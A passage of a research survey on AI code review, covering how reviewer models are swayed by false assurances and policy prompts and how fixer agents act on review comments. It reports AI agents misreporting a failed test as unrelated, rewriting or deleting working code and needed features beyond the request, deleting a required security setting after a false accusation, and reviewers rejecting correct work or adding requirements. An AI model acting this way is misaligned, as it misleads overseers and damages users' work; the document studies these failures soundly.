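Unlike "marked safe," an agent's messages often contain claims about particular parts of the code that a reviewer can check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models treat such claims. Models judged C and C++ functions using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. For vulnerable functions, the researchers wrote false assurances that a missing safety check was present, citing a line for it. In one case, the cited line only returned an error code. For repaired functions, they wrote false alarms that an existing check was missing. They compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of notes alone could not explain the results.

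False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's chat model detected from 75% to 64%. In a replication with seven new models, the detection rate fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy on repaired functions in any of the eleven model configurations. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

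The DeepSeek model disputed the notes in 80% of its answers after a false alarm but in only 28% after a false assurance. It could refute most claims of both kinds. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. False alarms prompted the model to search, while false assurances seem to have led it to stop searching.

This qualifies the finding that context only changes how readily models flag problems. In the replication, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points *away* from "vulnerable". If context only changed how readily models flag problems, both should have moved verdicts towards their respective claims by similar amounts. The two studies are compatible if models check a claim about a specific operation but, when given only a verdict, simply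 lean towards or against it.

Telling the reviewer to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose the wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, an increase that could be due to chance. It worked better to have a separate call to the model check every claim against the code, then show the reviewer which claims had failed. This raised the DeepSeek model's detection from 54% to 66% on unseen functions with false assurances. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

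Removing all assurances is not a good alternative. It did not improve detection when the assurances were false, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. True notes seem to have helped by directing the reviewer to the right operation.

The experiment used single functions, and a careful reader could use the code to refute every false assurance. An agent's assurances may be harder to check. If the library's agent wrote that members were meant to see the same columns as staff, the reviewer could not find the mistake by reading the code and would have to consult the conversation or the librarian.

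### Approval policies and review prompts

Organisations may also tell a reviewer how strict to be. This should affect the reviewer's decision but not its estimate of the risk. Suppose a reviewer thinks a change has a probability *p* of being faulty, and accepting a faulty change is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. The expected loss is 10*p* from accepting the change and 1 − *p* from rejecting it, so the reviewer should reject if *p* is at least 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The reviewer's estimate of *p* should be the same under both policies because the evidence for a fault is the same.

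Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, found that the probability of failure an AI reviewer reports can depend on the costs and threshold in its prompt. Four AI reviewers assessed changes to Python projects, with one working change and one faulty change for each of 360 problems. Between matched calls that differed only in the costs and threshold, the reported probability moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points. Most of this was random variation, since repeated calls with an identical prompt also gave different numbers. Subtracting that variation leaves 2.0 to 6.8 points, and for DeepSeek the remainder is too small to distinguish from zero.

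When the prompt described a higher penalty for accepting faulty changes, three of the four reviewers perversely reported a *lower* average probability of failure. Grok's average hardly changed. Under the strict policy, rejecting everything would have incurred a penalty of 1 unit per problem, because it turns away one working change. The reviewers' own decisions incurred between 1.4 and 3.7 units, because they accepted too many faulty changes. When Kudum and colleagues applied the same strict threshold to the probabilities the reviewers had given under equal penalties, the total fell to between 1.0 and 1.1 units per problem.

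Their remedy is to ask the reviewer for the risk without mentioning the policy, and to let ordinary code apply the costs. This keeps the policy from distorting the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. Under the strict policy, the resulting system rejected every change, since none of the reviewers could identify a working change with enough confidence. The test also used an artificial mix in which half the changes worked and half were faulty, and the reviewers could not run code.

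Asking a reviewer for a more thorough answer can change how strict it is. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), asking for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct programs that reviewers rejected by about five percentage points and barely changed how many faulty ones they accepted. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise concludes that prompt design mainly changes which errors a reviewer makes and does not guarantee better judgement.

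### Which parts of the agent's view to pass on

An agent's messages contain both what the user wants and the agent's opinion of how well the work meets that request. The opinion is the riskier part to give a reviewer. A bare verdict such as "passed all checks" can make some reviewers more likely to approve, and a specific assurance can stop them from checking the thing that is wrong. Putting the work in the reviewer's own turns of the conversation adds another bias, which starting a new conversation avoids. Naming the model that wrote the work seems mostly harmless, as long as nothing suggests how good that model is.

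These experiments do not give a similar reason to withhold the request, the user's later answers or the stated constraints from the reviewer. Only Song's two studies varied whether the reviewer saw the request, and the errors planted in them had little to do with the request. In the trajectory experiment, reviewers that read the agent's messages found more problems than reviewers that saw only the diff, even though the messages included the agent's own explanations. Showing a reviewer both requirements and reassurance can therefore be better than showing it neither.

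The agent's interpretation of the request lies between the two. "Members should see the same columns as staff" was the library agent's guess, though it looks like a requirement. None of these experiments measured what happens when a reviewer reads such a guess. Estes and colleagues propose labelling it as the agent's own, which would at least let the reviewer compare it with the librarian's words. However, instructions and labels have not reliably protected reviewers against false assurances.

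An agent's assurance that it has met a requirement is often worded almost the same as the requirement. The library's reviewer can test the work against "Polish titles must display correctly at the front desk", but if it is told "Polish titles display correctly at the front desk", it has a reason to check other things instead. A review tool could pass on the requirement with the work and send the agent's assurance to a separate check, which would need to open the file in the front desk's old spreadsheet program.

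## Experiments on false alarms and on agents that act on them

A false alarm does little harm if someone reads and dismisses it. It can do much more harm if it goes to a fixer, an agent that changes the work in response to review comments. A fixer that took the library reviewer's comment as an instruction would add the books still on loan, and the librarian would get a list she had already said she did not want. The harm depends on how often reviewers object to correct work and on what fixers do with the objections.

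### Correct programs that reviewers reject

Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject code that meets a written requirement. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks from three collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged without running each program whether it met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for reasons, and the longest asked for reasons and, if the answer was no, corrected code.

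GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it had to give reasons, and 73.2% when it also had to supply a fix. Asking Mistral's model for reasons, however, lowered its rate of wrongful rejections on HumanEval from 35.9% to 31.1%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by the reason the model gave. In 14.1% of them the model had added a requirement that the task did not contain, and in 11.7% it had misread one. These two groups, about a quarter of the total, are the closest match to a task-frame mismatch. In the largest group, 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In these cases the model may have understood the requirement differently or made a mistake in following the code, so the true share of mismatches could be higher.

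Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models in November 2026 and found far fewer wrongful rejections (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*).

| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
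| The same six, labels checked with stronger tests, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same six, disputed labels checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the apparent false alarms were caused by faults in the benchmark. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed. In one MBPP task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The supposedly correct program returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A reviewer would be right to reject this program, but the benchmark would count the rejection as an error. The last row may make the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

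Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most of the work is correct. Farrag calculates that if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about a third of the rejections under the longest prompt would still be of correct code. A stronger model raised fewer false alarms. With that prompt and the labels from the stronger tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. The ability to run code did not obviously help. OpenAI's Codex agent, running on GPT-6.2 Astra, rejected 26 of 143 correct HumanEval programs, although some of these may have had real defects. In 168 of the 171 runs in which it executed commands, it replaced the program with its own version and never ran the original.

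AI reviewers of chip designs show a similar imbalance. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 11 of 12 models missed at most 3.5% of bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Having weaker models write their reasoning before the verdict removed much of their excess rejection of correct designs. Jin and Chen's longest prompt, which included a request for a fix, asked for the verdict first. That request may therefore have raised rejections by suggesting that something needed fixing, rather than by making the models reason more.

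### A correct change that review broke

In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue had one agent write code for SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a second review it, and a third address the review. Each agent worked in its own session, without seeing the others' conversations. The reviewer was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review or Imbue's own open-source tool, Vet.

In one task, the web browser qutebrowser misread colours when a user gave the hue as a percentage. Claude Opus corrected the scaling, and its change passed every test. Vet then pointed out that Opus had not added tests for the change and asked for some that covered percentages and boundary values. Claude Sonnet, the fixer, wrote them, but also changed how the code rounded colour values, which Vet had not mentioned. When Sonnet ran the tests, the one for `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)`, which is opaque white,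 failed. Sonnet said the failure was "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the work, although its new rounding had caused the failure.

Vet was right that tests were missing. Sonnet treated the request for them as a reason to revisit the calculation, a habit that Imbue calls overreach. It may have misunderstood how much the reviewer wanted, or understood and done more anyway. Sonnet also explained the failed test incorrectly. Without this separate mistake, the damage would probably not have remained.

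Such damage was rare. The mean score across the tasks did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the fixer did not change the score. Some solutions improved, including an addition to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. It had failed one of 23 tests, and it passed all 23 after each of four fixer set-ups addressed the review. To test only for damage, Imbue took 15 solutions that already passed every test. Vet raised issues on eight of them, and six of those issues were requests for tests. One solution broke after the fixer worked on it. One in 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. The audits of SWE-Bench Pro described earlier also give reason to distrust some of its tests.

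### Comments read too broadly or too narrowly

A fixer that added current loans to the librarian's list would have understood the reviewer correctly. The reviewer would have misunderstood the task, and correcting that misunderstanding would prevent the damage. In the colour example, the reviewer's comment was sound, but the fixer went beyond it. This mismatch between reviewer and fixer can remain even when the reviewer knows exactly what the user wants.

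More explanation from the reviewer can make overreach worse. In another of Imbue's tasks, Opus had reworked the way Ansible connects to SELinux, a Linux security system, and its code passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review found a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. When Sonnet received only a summary of these comments, it dealt with all three in four lines, and the code still passed 16 tests. When Sonnet received the full comments, including the reviewer's analysis, it restructured the connection across eight files, and the code passed only 8.

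In 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed 46 lines on average with full comments and 19 with summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. A few big rewrites account for much of the difference. If each average covers 16 trials, leaving out Sonnet's largest change in each condition reduces its averages to about 26 and 10 lines. The gap remains, but it is based on very few runs.

Imbue originally told the fixer to fix the issues identified. When Imbue allowed it to skip issues it wasn't confident about, Sonnet stopped causing severe regressions, and the exact wording made little difference. Opus, which had rarely overreached, behaved much as before. A fixer allowed to skip issues may also skip real defects, so Imbue suggests that people look at whatever it leaves.

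Agents also do unrequested work when nobody has reviewed them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) analysed 7,660 successful runs and found that on average 11% of the code units in a change were unnecessary. Of those, 89% altered what the program did.

An agent can also read a reviewer's comment too narrowly. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests and gave agents the findings of CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company sells. One pull request added a required argument to a shared function but left it out of four existing calls. The checker reported only one of the four. In four of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call, although it fixed the whole problem in every run without the checker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the argument a default value, which fixed all four calls.

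Fixers sometimes removed a defect by removing the feature that contained it, even though the project needed the feature. For example, if a new file breaks a rule about the project's structure, deleting the file ends the violation. When Fable reviewed and fixed pull requests without the checker, it removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. It did so in 17 runs when it had the checker's findings, and in none when the checker also reported deletions. For Sonnet, the corresponding figures were 31, 29 and 2.

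The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether a stronger fixer is safer. Opus overreached less than Sonnet in Imbue's trials, but Fable, the largest model in Wynter's, removed features most often when it worked alone.

### How agents respond to mistaken criticism

A fixer can protect correct work by ignoring a bad comment. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 mathematics problems. When it reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. It then kept 15 of those answers and changed the other 3 to wrong ones. A reviewer from another company, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one correct solution and raised the final score to 64 without losing any right answers. Self-review raised the score to 58, a gain that could be due to chance. A reviewer that often rejects correct work can therefore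 seem better than it is if the fixer ignores many of its comments, and it would do more harm if the fixer followed them more often.

Many agents act on false accusations. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which a message or file falsely blamed correct work for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work but could not reach the facts that would settle the matter. Agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and in about 60% with the two least resistant. The accusations imitated colleagues and project files more than AI reviewers, so the rates may not apply to code review.

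In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved security certificate setting for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the setting for encrypted connections and that no replacement existed, but it deleted the setting anyway. The agent already had the relevant facts, so better information about the task would not have helped.

Mao and colleagues then told agents to undo verified work only if they could present new, checkable evidence. This cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%, averaged over two models in four harnesses. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so the experiment didn't test whether the rule also made agents dismiss real defects.

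*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents made an unnecessary edit after 56–80% of mistaken complaints about code they had tested. When they first recorded which claims about the code they had tested, the figure fell to 23–50%. Two simpler methods treated unfinished code as if the agent had already verified it, and left more than half of the real bugs uncorrected. The record of tested claims let an agent defend the finished parts and still accept bug reports on the rest.

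### When review and repair improve the result

Human developers can reject mistaken review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that 43.3% of the comments developers rejected from one AI reviewer were false positives. When an agent acts on the comments automatically, no developer is there to reject the mistaken ones, so the value of the process depends on whether it fixes more than it breaks.

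Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted both on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a draft program. A second model read the problem and the draft, then returned a final program without running any code. Because the reviewer made the fixes itself, no other model could misread its comments.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Repaired | Broken | Correct after |
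|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Part of the pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a share *q* of the drafts is correct, and review repairs a fraction *f* of the wrong drafts and breaks a fraction *b* of the correct ones. The share of correct work then changes by

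(1 − *q*)*f* − *qb*

which is positive only if *q* is below *f* / (*f* + *b*). GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Opus's 10 wrong drafts and broke 13 of its 106 correct ones, so *f* is 30% and *b* is about 12%. At those rates, review helps only if fewer than about 71% of the drafts are correct, and 91% of Opus's were. A reviewer that is useful to a weak writer can thus harm a strong one without becoming any worse. The estimate of *f* comes from only ten drafts, however, and GPT-5.5 repaired a much larger share of its own wrong drafts.

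Xiang and colleagues read individual cases and found that the reviewer tended to rewrite a working draft when it did harm and to repair one detail when it helped. In one problem, GPT-5.5 replaced Opus's working method for tracking a median with a different data structure, and the new program failed. The prompt may have encouraged such rewrites, because it asked the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs. Some repairs were trivial. At least one only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading the draft.

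Results on larger software tasks resemble Imbue's, where the average stayed flat. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own changes for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Seven failing changes then passed and two passing ones failed. It also edited 86 of the 405 changes that passed both before and after, so most of its edits to working code had no effect the tests could detect. In a separate comparison with Claude on 44 tasks, an ordinary review reduced the number solved from 33 to 32.

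Agents may edit correct work just because they were asked to review it. Wynter gave agents five pull requests with no planted defect and told them to review each one and fix any problems. Haiku edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable edited it in 80% and removed the feature in the other 20%. When Haiku and Sonnet instead received comments from GitHub's Copilot reviewer, each edited the correct code in 12 of 15 runs, and the comments did not significantly raise the number of planted defects they fixed in other pull requests. The checker CodeAssure reported no problems in the five correct pull requests, and agents that used it left the code alone in all 75 runs. But Wynter told those agents to fix reported findings rather than look for problems, so the narrower instruction may explain the result as well as the checker does.

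## What deployed AI reviewers comment on and what developers do with it

In most of the experiments, the researchers knew which work was correct. Ordinary work on GitHub has no known correct version to compare against, but hundreds of thousands of AI review comments on it are public, and developers often explain in their replies what the reviewer got wrong about the task.

### What a reviewer needs to know

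In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of their review comments. Finding defects was the main motive for review, but fewer comments than expected were about defects. Understanding the change mattered most in reviewing, and the tools of the time did little to help reviewers do it.

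Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, sorted 900 review discussions from three large open-source projects and found seven things that human reviewers need to know. Reviewers ask whether a different solution would work, whether they have understood the change correctly, why the author made it, how it fits the surrounding code, whether it is necessary, who has the expertise to judge it, and whether the author should split it up. According to the summary in *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023), the first two are the most important.

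A human reviewer with questions about any of this can ask the author. When the author is an agent, some of the answers may be in its trajectory. Estes and colleagues, who proposed the trajectory summaries discussed earlier, identified which ones. They added four information needs that matter more with agents: evidence that the change works, its impact and completeness, whether the description matches the code, and where the change came from.

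| What the reviewer needs to know | What the trajectory could supply | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether another solution would work | Edits the agent discarded, and the checks that followed | Partly |
| Whether the reviewer has understood the change, and why the agent made it | The agent's stated reasons for the edits it kept | Partly |
| How it fits the surrounding code | Files the agent read but did not change | Partly |
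| Whether it is necessary | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Partly |
| Who has the expertise to judge it | Nothing | No |
| Whether to split it | Edits grouped by the sub-goal they served | Partly |
| Whether it works | Checks run after the last edit, and who wrote them | Partly |
| Its impact and completeness | Whether the agent looked up other uses of the code it changed | Partly |
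| Whether the description matches the code | The agent's claims set against recorded events | Partly |
| Where it came from | The agent, the model and the task prompt | Directly |

The agent's reasons are less useful than they look for checking whether it understood the task. The library agent's reason for copying the staff export's columns explains the code but doesn't show what the librarian wanted. Her actual words are in the task prompt, which Estes and colleagues list only as a record of where the change came from.

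### What AI reviewers write

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation starts with a comment on particular lines of code. AI reviewers started 155,397 of them, but only 928 of those were about code that an agent had submitted. In 872 of these, the same product had written and reviewed the code. The study counts code as an agent's only if the agent's own account opened the pull request, so some of the "human" code probably came from agents. Still, most of the study's results describe AI reviewers looking at people's work.

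More than 95% of the AI reviewers' opening comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement. Human reviewers also suggested many improvements, but they asked about context, reasons or intent in 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agent-written code. One reviewer asked why the author was removing a fake login credential from a test. When the study's categories are added up, about 43% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code contained a question of some kind, compared with 4% of AI reviewers' comments on human-written code and under 2% of their comments on agent-written code.

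An AI reviewer that is unsure what the user wants therefore tends to state its guess as a finding. The library's reviewer, for example, wrote that the loan history was incomplete. If it had asked whether the list should include books still on loan, the agent could have answered from its conversation with the librarian, and a fixer would have had no instruction to carry out. But such questions may go unanswered, because at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started received no reply.

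*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) looked only at pull requests by agents. It used a language model to sort 19,007 comments by human and AI reviewers into 12 themes, and the model agreed with a human annotator on 79% of a test sample. Functionality and logic made up 38.5% of the comments, restructuring 14%, documentation 11.4% and style 10.3%. Another 10% asked the agent to undo or restore something. Some of these are probably disagreements about scope, where the agent changed code the reviewer thought it should have left alone, but reviewers also ask for a revert when a change is broken.

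### How often developers act on the comments

Published acceptance rates for AI review range from about 17% to more than 70%. Much of this spread comes from what the researchers counted.

Zhong and colleagues counted a code suggestion (replacement lines that a developer can apply directly) as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to it. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* instead used developers' written replies to CodeRabbit's AI reviewer in 239 projects. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether someone had marked the discussion as resolved for comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Trębacz and colleagues report how often developers changed their code in response to OpenAI's own reviewer.

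| Study | Comments | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 88,011 code suggestions by AI reviewers | Merged code moved closer to the suggestion | 16.6% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that got a reply | The reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments by OpenAI's reviewer inside the company | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
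| Cynthia and colleagues | 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 71.4% |

Developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions and 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, so the gap is real. But the measure is strict, because a developer who agrees with a comment and fixes the problem in another way counts as not having adopted it. Zhong and colleagues read 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a response. In 24.0% of them, someone had applied a different fix, and in 11.2%, someone said the problem was fixed but the researchers found no matching change. When they instead counted any later change that addressed the comment, 24.5% of AI reviewers' comments on human-written code led to a change without further discussion, compared with 30.9% of their comments on agent-written code and 47.6% of human reviewers' comments on human-written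 code.

The 71.4% can include comments that developers rejected, since a developer can also mark a discussion resolved to dismiss it. It also leaves out some accepted comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that were still marked unresolved and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them. The rates by product were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Copilot's comments were spread over design, documentation and defects, while about 88% of the resolved comments by the other two concerned functional defects.

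CodeRabbit's acceptance rate covers only the comments that developers replied to, about 9% of the 332,693 it wrote in these projects. The true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers ignored all the other comments, to 94%, if they acted on all of them without replying. Among the comments with replies, 56.3% were classed as rejected and 7.3% led to a discussion among developers. The rejected share may be too high, because the language model that sorted the replies had to class as a rejection any reply that neither accepted the comment nor brought in a colleague, even one that only asked CodeRabbit whether it was sure.

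Developers are also more likely to act on a comment when doing so is easy. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, they acted on 75.5% of comments with ready-made code and 64.6% of those without it. Ready-made code was a better predictor of whether developers acted than the comment's clarity, relevance or length. But all the predictors together did only slightly better than chance, so whether developers act on a comment depends mostly on other factors.

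### How many rejections come from a different view of the task

Developers who reject a comment often explain why. For the 17,500 rejected CodeRabbit comments, the study sorted the explanations as follows.

| Developer's reason | Share of rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reported problem does not exist | 43.3% | CodeRabbit warned of endless page loading, but the server decides when to stop |
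| The weakness is intentional | 23.7% | A prototype deliberately has no error handling |
| The developer prefers it this way | 18.3% | Repetitive test code is readable enough |
| The comment is out of scope | 10.0% | A remark about styling on a change that only reorganises one component |
| Someone has already dealt with it | 4.7% | The project already tracks the outdated library |

Rejections for intentional weaknesses and out-of-scope comments most closely match cases where the agent and its reviewer understand the task differently. Together they make up 33.7% of rejections, or 19% of all comments that got a reply. Including preferences would raise the share of rejections to 52%, but many preferences are matters of taste that no task description would cover.

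Cynthia and colleagues' sample gives a similar result. Leaving out the 114 comments that developers had in fact accepted, 356 unresolved discussions remain. In 120 of these, also about a third, the developer said that the code suited a constraint of the project, that the behaviour was intended, or that the drawback was an acceptable trade-off. In one case, an AI reviewer complained that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that it was supposed to stay until the page next loaded. Incorrect comments accounted for another 67 discussions. (The study's summary seems to say that 72% of rejections were due to design decisions, but the 72% is the share of those rejections that came from a project's most active developers.)

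A third is only a rough estimate. Some false positives also come from missing information about the task. CodeRabbit's warning about endless loading was reasonable given only the browser code, but it was wrong because of an assumption about the server that the developer had never needed to write down. On the other hand, developers can easily reply "that's intentional" about a weakness they would rather not fix. The reviewer may also have known the intention and objected anyway.

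From September 2023 to September 2025, the share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers rejected fell by about half a percentage point a month. Among the rejections, the share caused by invalid comments fell by 0.3 points a month, while the share caused by intentional choices and preferences rose by the same amount. The study concludes that CodeRabbit was getting better technically but still could not adapt to what developers intended. If both trends were steady, invalid comments fell from roughly 39% to 27% of all comments with replies, while comments that clashed with an intention or a preference stayed at about 23%. These clashes therefore made up more of the rejections without becoming more common. Better models seem to have reduced only the technical mistakes, as one would expect if the reviewer still lacked information about what developers intended or preferred.

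### OpenAI's account of its own reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues explain how OpenAI decides whether its reviewer should make a comment at all. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should then post a comment if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. An automatic fixer that acts on every comment skips the 5-minute check, but a false alarm may lead it to damage working code. If repairing that damage takes 100 minutes, the threshold rises to 63%. A reviewer tuned for human readers may therefore comment too often for an automatic fixer.

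OpenAI also separates the reviewer it deploys from the checks it uses to train coding models. The training checks can have extra information about the task, which gives them something close to the user's frame, so they can enforce instructions precisely without inferring what the developer meant. The deployed reviewer often has to guess that frame from incomplete specifications, and Trębacz and colleagues want it to avoid claiming to know the developer's intent.

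The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the reviewer stays effective on the work of its own underlying model, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request are not directly comparable. These figures would not reveal the most worrying failure, in which the reviewer misreads a request in the same way as Codex. The reviewer would then not comment on the resulting defect, and the share of its comments that led to changes would stay the same.

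Over 80% of the reactions to the reviewer's comments on GitHub were positive, but reacting takes a click and most readers probably don't do it. By October 2025, the reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

### Agreement is not correctness

An acceptance rate depends on the developers' judgement as well as the quality of the comments. Suppose 60% of one reviewer's comments are correct, and developers accept 80% of the correct comments and 30% of the mistaken ones. The overall acceptance rate is 60%. Suppose only 40% of a second reviewer's comments are correct, but the developers using it are less critical and accept 90% of the correct comments and 40% of the mistaken ones. The acceptance rate is also 60%, but 40% of the accepted comments are mistaken, compared with 20% for the first reviewer.

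People who know a project well seem to judge comments differently. In the unresolved discussions Cynthia and colleagues studied, the most active developers cited an intentional design decision in 29% of cases and accepted the comment in 19%. For other contributors, the figures were 17% and 32%. The less active contributors may have received better comments, or made more mistakes that needed fixing. But some may have accepted comments that a maintainer would have rejected as contrary to the design, and those would be recorded as successes.

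At OpenAI, authors often use Codex to deal with the reviewer's comments. The experiments on false accusations found that agents tend to act on mistaken criticism, so an unknown part of the 52.7% may come from Codex acting on comments that were wrong.

A rejected comment can also be correct. The prototype without error handling was a function that fetched details of a polling station's election board. CodeRabbit correctly warned that a failed request could cause an unhandled error, though the developer was right that a prototype could do without a safeguard. If the prototype became the finished product, the comment would have been worth following, but it would still be recorded as rejected. The CodeRabbit study tested a small model that predicts which comments developers will reject, so that a tool can suppress them. The best version had an F1 score of 76%. Because such a filter is trained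 on developers' reactions, it would also suppress correct comments that they tend to dismiss.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

The agent's own description is often the reviewer's main source on the purpose of a change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) checked 23,247 agent-written pull requests for descriptions that did not fit the code. It scored each one on whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were highly inconsistent.

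The score is crude. On 600 human-labelled pull requests, it flagged 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. Correcting for missed cases and false flags would raise the estimate to about 2.4%, but this is very approximate because the researchers chose the 600 to cover every level of the score, not to represent the whole collection.

Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 pull request descriptions that partly or wholly didn't match the code. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that were not in the code. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it was little more than placeholder text. Projects merged 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others.

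Much of that gap comes from GitHub's Copilot agent, which wrote 234 of the 406. Projects merged only eight of those 234. For the other four agents together, the gap was smaller, with merge rates of about 62% and 82%. Many of Copilot's cases may have been unfinished work, and a project would not merge an empty change however well the description read. Gong and colleagues advise human reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents announced a plan and never carried it out.

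An AI reviewer can compare the description with the diff to find changes that were claimed but not made. An omission from the description is harder to interpret. If the description mentions only half of the change, a reviewer that treats it as a statement of scope may object to the other half, even if the user asked for it. A description can also match the code exactly when the code isn't what the user wanted. This was true of the library agent's description, so Gong and colleagues' method would probably not have flagged it.

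### Pull requests that nobody comments on

Duma and colleagues found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. In the projects where they could compare agents with people, the figure was 28.9% for agents' pull requests and 34.5% for people's. The high overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with the projects in which agents work than with who wrote the code. Someone may also have read a pull request that has no recorded review, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything.

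Agent-written and human-written pull requests differ more in who reviews them. Across all the agent-written pull requests, AI reviewers wrote 71.6% of the comments. Of the comments that people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' work and under 2% of those on people's work. A developer may first say what the original request left out in these instructions, and an AI reviewer that saw the pull request earlier would not have seen them.

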